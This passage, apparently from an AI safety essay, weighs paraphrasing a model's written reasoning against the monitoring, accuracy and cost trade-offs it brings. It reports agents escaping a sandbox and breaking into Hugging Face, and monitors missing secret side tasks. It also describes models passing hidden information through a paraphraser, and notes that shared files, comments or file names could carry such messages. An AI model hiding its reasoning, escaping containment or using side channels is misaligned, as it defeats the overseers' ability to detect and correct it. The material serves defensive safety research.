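The table uses the running example, in which the original trace takes 333 seconds and costs 50 cents to write, and each model reads each text once. "Stopping early" means saving a quarter of the tokens, and the figures exclude the time and cost of the small model that decides when to stop. "Redrawing" means the generator redoes 5% of tasks once. No combination covers reasoning that the generator never writes down, unless its actions reveal that reasoning.

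| Combination | What it covers | Extra computing | Extra waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the original and the actions | Harmful plans in plain words, and visibly harmful actions | 5% | About a second |
| The same monitor, with redrawing | The same, and it replaces flagged outputs | 10% | About a second, and 5.6 minutes more on 5% of tasks |
| Rewording alone | Encoded reasoning | 44% | 2.4 minutes |
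| Rewording, with a monitor that reads both versions | Encoded reasoning, plain plans and the paraphraser's mistakes | 53% | 2.4 minutes |
| Monitor on every task, rewording on the 5% with the highest stakes | Plain plans everywhere, encoded reasoning where it could do most harm | 7% | About a second, and 2.4 minutes more on 5% of tasks |
| Stopping early alone | Hidden messages in the last part of the trace | 25% less | 1.4 minutes less |
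| Rewording and stopping early | Encoded reasoning, with less text in which to hide it | 8% | 25 seconds |
| Rewording, stopping early, a monitor that reads both versions, and redrawing | Encoded reasoning, plain plans and the paraphraser's mistakes, with less text for the monitor to read | 20% | 26 seconds, and 6 minutes more on 5% of tasks |

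## Deciding when the protection is worth the loss

Rewording is worth using on a task when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the lost work, the computing and the delay. A deployer can measure all three of these downsides fairly well, but no one has measured the harm prevented. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing how much harm a deployer would have to believe rewording prevents to justify using it.

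### The decision rule

Reword a task if:

p × r × D > d × v + c + w

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that, in one task, the generator uses encoded reasoning in a way that would cause serious harm if nothing stopped it | Unknown |
| r | Share of that harm that rewording would prevent and the other safeguards would not | 0.3 |
| D | Damage if the harm happens | $10 million |
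| d | Drop in the generator's success rate | 0.015 |
| v | Value of a successful task | $20 |
| c | Extra computing | $0.10 |
| w | Cost of the delay | $0.05 |

In the example, an agent does a job worth $20, and rewording lowers its success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which loses an average of 30 cents per task. Computing adds 10 cents, roughly the list price of having Claude Haiku 5.5 reword 12,000 tokens of Fable 5.2's reasoning and having Fable read the result. The delay adds 5 cents, bringing the total cost of rewording to 45 cents per task.

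On the other side of the rule, r × D is $3 million. Dividing 45 cents by $3 million gives a break-even chance of harm of about 1 in 6.7 million tasks. Rewording is worth the cost if the deployer thinks harm is more likely than that.

A company that runs a million such tasks a year would spend $450,000 a year on rewording. If the other safeguards stopped 70% of attempts, the company would break even if it expected the generator to attempt something this harmful about once every seven years.

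The term r is the easiest to get wrong. A deployer who leaves it out credits rewording with preventing harm that the monitor, access limits or a human reviewer would have stopped anyway. In the example, this makes rewording look more than three times as valuable as it is.

Harm from attacks without written reasoning doesn't belong on the left side, and these attacks don't count towards p, however serious they are. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, some of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks in OpenAI's simulations contained only tool commands.

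D and v are easy to set too low. D should include damage to other people, even if the deployer would never pay for it. v should include the cost of cleaning up after a failed task. If a failure costs $80 to repair on top of the lost $20, the same 1.5-point drop costs $1.50 per task instead of 30 cents.

### How far the answer can move

The table keeps the cost at 45 cents and shows how the break-even chance changes with r and D.

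| | D = $1 million | D = $10 million | D = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| r = 0.1 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 220 million |
| r = 0.3 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 670 million |

The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of 30,000, and none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. Uncertainty about the costs matters much less. With r at 0.3 and D at $10 million, the break-even chance would be 1 in 20 million if rewording caused no loss of accuracy, and 1 in 1.1 million if it caused the largest published loss, 13 points. Cheaper computing would barely change the decision, because the 30 cents of lost work would remain. Even if the computing and the delay cost nothing, the break-even chance would only fall from 1.5 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

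A clean record doesn't settle the question either. A company that has seen no serious harm in N tasks can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. This is an upper bound on p × r, because the record covers only harm that got past the other safeguards. In the example, p × r breaks even at 4.5 in 100 million. After a million clean tasks, the true rate could still be 67 times the break-even rate. The company would need about 67 million clean tasks to be equally confident that the rate is below break-even, and would have to be sure that it would have noticed the harm.

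Simulations have the same problem. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and Financial Express reports that Astra produced roughly half as many higher-severity warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging for behaviour that a monitor can see. But if harm from encoded reasoning occurred at the break-even rate, OpenAI would need to run about 120 simulations of that size to expect one case.

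Tests of the generator itself are more useful, because p depends mostly on whether the generator encodes its reasoning at all. If a deployer thinks there is a 1% chance that the generator has learnt to encode its reasoning and would use this against its developers, and expects such a generator to try in one task out of 10,000, then p is 1 in a million, more than six times the break-even chance. If better tests lowered the 1% to 0.1%, p would be 1 in 10 million, and rewording would no longer be worth the loss. OpenAI found no hidden reasoning in Astra's maths tests, which is evidence of this kind.

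METR's tests provide some indirect evidence about r. If a model successfully encoded its reasoning, a monitor could use only the model's actions. In the tests, monitors that saw only actions missed 28% of one model's secret side tasks and 48% of another's, so 0.3 is a reasonable starting point. It may be too high for a deployer who also limits access and has people review the work.

The speed of the response matters too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate September incident, the system took less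 than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

A team that responds this quickly can stop harm that takes hours to develop, so r is small for that kind of harm. It can't do much about an agent that deletes a database in ten seconds. The replay also provides little evidence about encoded reasoning, because the agents in the break-in left readable reasoning behind. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* notes that much of what people know about the incident comes from it.

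### Four deployments compared

The rule's results vary widely between uses. The figures below are illustrative guesses, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact odds.

| Deployment | Cost of rewording | D | r | Break-even chance per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | $0.13 | $10,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Coding agent with limited access | $0.45 | $100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
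| Agent doing AI research inside a laboratory | $150 | $1 billion | 0.3 | 1 in 2 million |
| Messages between many agents | $0.15 | $10 million | 0.3 | 1 in 20 million |

For a chat assistant, most of the cost comes from waiting. Rewording 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 23 seconds at the speeds given earlier, and that wait is worth 19 cents to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. The table uses 10 cents because people often do something else while they wait, and adds 2 cents for computing and 1 cent for lost accuracy. The assistant can't act on its own, so a bad answer would usually do damage only if a person followed it. Rewording would be worth the cost only if encoded reasoning threatened serious harm in at least one chat out of 23,000, and no published test suggests a rate close to that.

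The coding agent costs as much to reword as the agent in the worked example, but it works in a sandbox and a person reviews its code before anyone uses it. Review keeps both D and r low, so the deployer would probably get more from spending the money on better review. If someone then gives the agent passwords to live systems, D might rise to $10 million and r to 0.3, and rewording would be worth its cost at a probability 300 times lower than in the sandbox. The deployer should therefore base the decision on what the agent can reach, and revisit it whenever that changes.

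An agent doing AI research could do far more damage than the other deployments, because it might tamper with the training or safety testing of the next model. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an update on their safety team at Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar (2026) want to be ready for a near future in which Gemini models drive AI research. The chance of harm may also be higher, because the work needs long written reasoning and a model trying to influence its successors would benefit greatly from hiding some of it.

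Rewording also costs the most in this setting. If a research job is worth $2,000 and rewording lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, as assumed in the table, the expected loss is $100. Computing adds $10 and delay adds $40, for a total of $150. If the success rate fell by 13 points instead, the total would be $310 and the break-even chance would be about 1 in 970,000. A laboratory could limit this cost by rewording reasoning only in work that touches training, safety tests or security, and not in routine experiments.

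The laboratory's other safeguards reduce some of the risk. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it can't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Cutting off the internet limits the damage an agent can do to outsiders, but does much less to stop it from sabotaging the research it was asked to do.

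Rewording the messages between agents looks like the best value of the four. The messages are short, agents write them for another reader, and the sending agent has already finished its reasoning. The assumed loss in the table is therefore only half a point on a $20 job, plus 5 cents for computing and delay. Many agents working together can also do more damage than one.

The paraphraser protects only the channel it rewrites, though. Agents can also leave information for each other in shared files, code comments or file names. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which is a good way to find channels a paraphraser would miss. Agents should also not train together with the paraphraser in place, because Schulz cites an experiment in which two models, after enough training against a paraphraser, could still pass hidden information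 through it.

This option also depends on agents continuing to use words, because a paraphraser can only rewrite text. They do at present, but Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, warn that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose whether their agents exchange internal values directly or receive parts of one another's KV cache.

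### The monitorability tax

Rewording is one of several safeguards that sacrifice performance or money to keep a model under supervision. The monitorability tax is the sacrifice made to keep a model's reasoning open to monitoring. Schulz uses the term for losses in training, such as a less efficient training run or a weaker model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures a version that the deployer bears every time the model runs.

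OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest. It then trained them all to reason on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model needed extra computing to do this, and it was slightly less capable than the large model would have been if it had used the same computing to reason for longer.

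A deployer could instead spend the 45 cents from the worked example on a smaller model that writes longer reasoning. A smaller model does less computation for each token than a larger one, so it has to write out more of its reasoning. This leaves less unwritten reasoning, which rewording can't affect. The smaller model might still use codes in its text, which rewording can help disrupt. A deployer could do both, but the longer traces would cost more to reword.

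Today the smaller model is probably the better choice for most deployers, because unwritten reasoning has measurably increased and no one has found a leading model encoding its reasoning without being taught to. The evidence for the smaller model is incomplete, however, because OpenAI trained each model only once, measured capability on tasks similar to the training tasks, and did not count waiting time, which would rise with longer reasoning.

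OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning the model wrote in response, especially if the model had reasoned little before its original answer. These results are preliminary, but follow-up questions have a practical advantage over paraphrasing because the deployer can ask them only when something looks odd, whereas paraphrasing brings its losses on every task, including harmless ones.

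### What developers have said they would pay

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that accepting a monitorability tax might become necessary as models improve and take on higher-stakes work. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not name the limit.

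A company that accepts this loss on its own may fall behind competitors that don't. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that companies should agree on shared bounds for monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called in *An Alien Mind* for mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

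OpenAI has accepted some delays for safety in general. In November it said it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

It has also accepted an architecture that could make monitoring harder. According to Understanding AI, looped layers are attractive because a model with 100 layers that runs them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

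Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October took a much stricter position in an open letter. They wrote that companies should not do anything that further reduces monitorability while still relying on it for safety. They believe they were fired over this issue, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Under the researchers' rule, a developer could not adopt a more efficient architecture that reduced monitorability, however large the gain, until it had another way to supervise the model.

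Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind see a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving. If readable reasoning disappears anyway, they expect to rely next on AI control. Redwood Research wants every company to publish a policy on how it will trade off performance against monitorability when developing new architectures.

None of these statements includes a figure for the tradeoff, such as how many points of accuracy a company would give up for the protection. A deployer who wants a figure for the decision rule has to set one themselves.

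### Where researchers differ on rewording

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt expected defences like theirs to cause a negligible loss on many tasks, and they looked forward to seeing them used in critical applications of powerful models. They said these defences were unsuitable for many other uses. They also wanted developers to test whether models can hide messages and to treat that ability as a dangerous capability. A deployer who followed their advice would start with that test.

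Roger, writing for Anthropic in 2025, was more cautious. He warned that rewording a model's reasoning into something unlike what it was used to might be very distracting, and that the model might do worse even if it was not encoding anything. He gave this as a reason to run the training test described earlier, not as advice to deployers, but it matters to them because a distracted model loses just as much work as one that has lost a code. Both effects add to d, but only the lost code is a reason to raise p.

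Schulz would add the paraphraser only when the model is deployed. If performance then stayed the same, Schulz would be somewhat reassured that the model does not encode its reasoning.

This means that rewording reduces performance least when it seems least necessary, since a small loss is also evidence that p is small. Rewording can still be worthwhile in that case, because performance tests mostly use ordinary tasks, and a generator might encode its reasoning only in rare tasks where readable reasoning would expose misbehavior. A deployer who finds almost no loss on ordinary tasks can protect against those rare cases while giving up little performance.

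Schulz's arrangement seems the most practical of these for a deployer, who can switch the paraphraser off if it does too much damage. Its main weakness is the distraction that Roger described. Hristov's coding agents mostly coped without special training, but the planning agents did not, so the deployer still has to test the arrangement.

### When to add, limit or drop it

Before running that test, the deployer should write down an estimate of p and work out the largest loss that would still be acceptable. Rearranging the rule gives:

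d < (p × r × D − c − w) / v

In the worked example, if p is 1 in a million, rewording prevents $3 of expected harm per task. Subtracting 15 cents for computing and delay and dividing by $20 gives the largest loss the deployer can accept, about 14 percentage points, which is more than any of the published losses. If p is 1 in 10 million, the limit is 0.75 percentage points, and few companies run enough tasks to measure a loss that small.

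If the whole range of plausible losses from the test is below the limit, the deployer should add rewording. If the range includes the limit, it makes sense to use rewording only on the highest-stakes tasks while collecting more results. If the whole range is above the limit, the deployer should first try a better paraphraser or better instructions, and drop the safeguard if they don't help.

Other results are reasons to add paraphrasing even when the loss is noticeable. A test may show that the generator can do useful encoded reasoning, or paraphrasing may lower the generator's accuracy but not that of the outside model described earlier. The action monitor may also start to catch less, which raises r.

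Rewording is not enough if a deployer finds that the generator is encoding its reasoning. Schulz argues that a developer who finds that a model can encode its reasoning must either stop basing its safety argument on monitoring that reasoning or retrain the model with less of the pressure that encourages encoding. Rewording could reduce the risk in the meantime, but the deployer should also remove any access that would let the generator do serious damage.

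If rewording hurts performance mainly on one kind of task, that is a reason to limit its use there. For example, a deployer might find that rewording hardly affects coding but ruins plans with many numbers. Exempting all planning would leave any encoded reasoning in planning tasks intact, so the exemption should cover only plans that can't do much harm. For other plans, the deployer could reword only the messages between agents, or have a person approve the final plan.

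A deployer should drop paraphrasing, however little it costs, if the generator can do the dangerous part of the task without written reasoning or if planted messages regularly survive the paraphraser. The money would be better spent on monitoring actions or restricting access.

The deployer has to repeat these tests for each new generator. A result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have been a poor guide to Astra. Astra controls its wording far better and writes more compactly, so the risk of encoding and the accuracy lost to rewording could both be higher.
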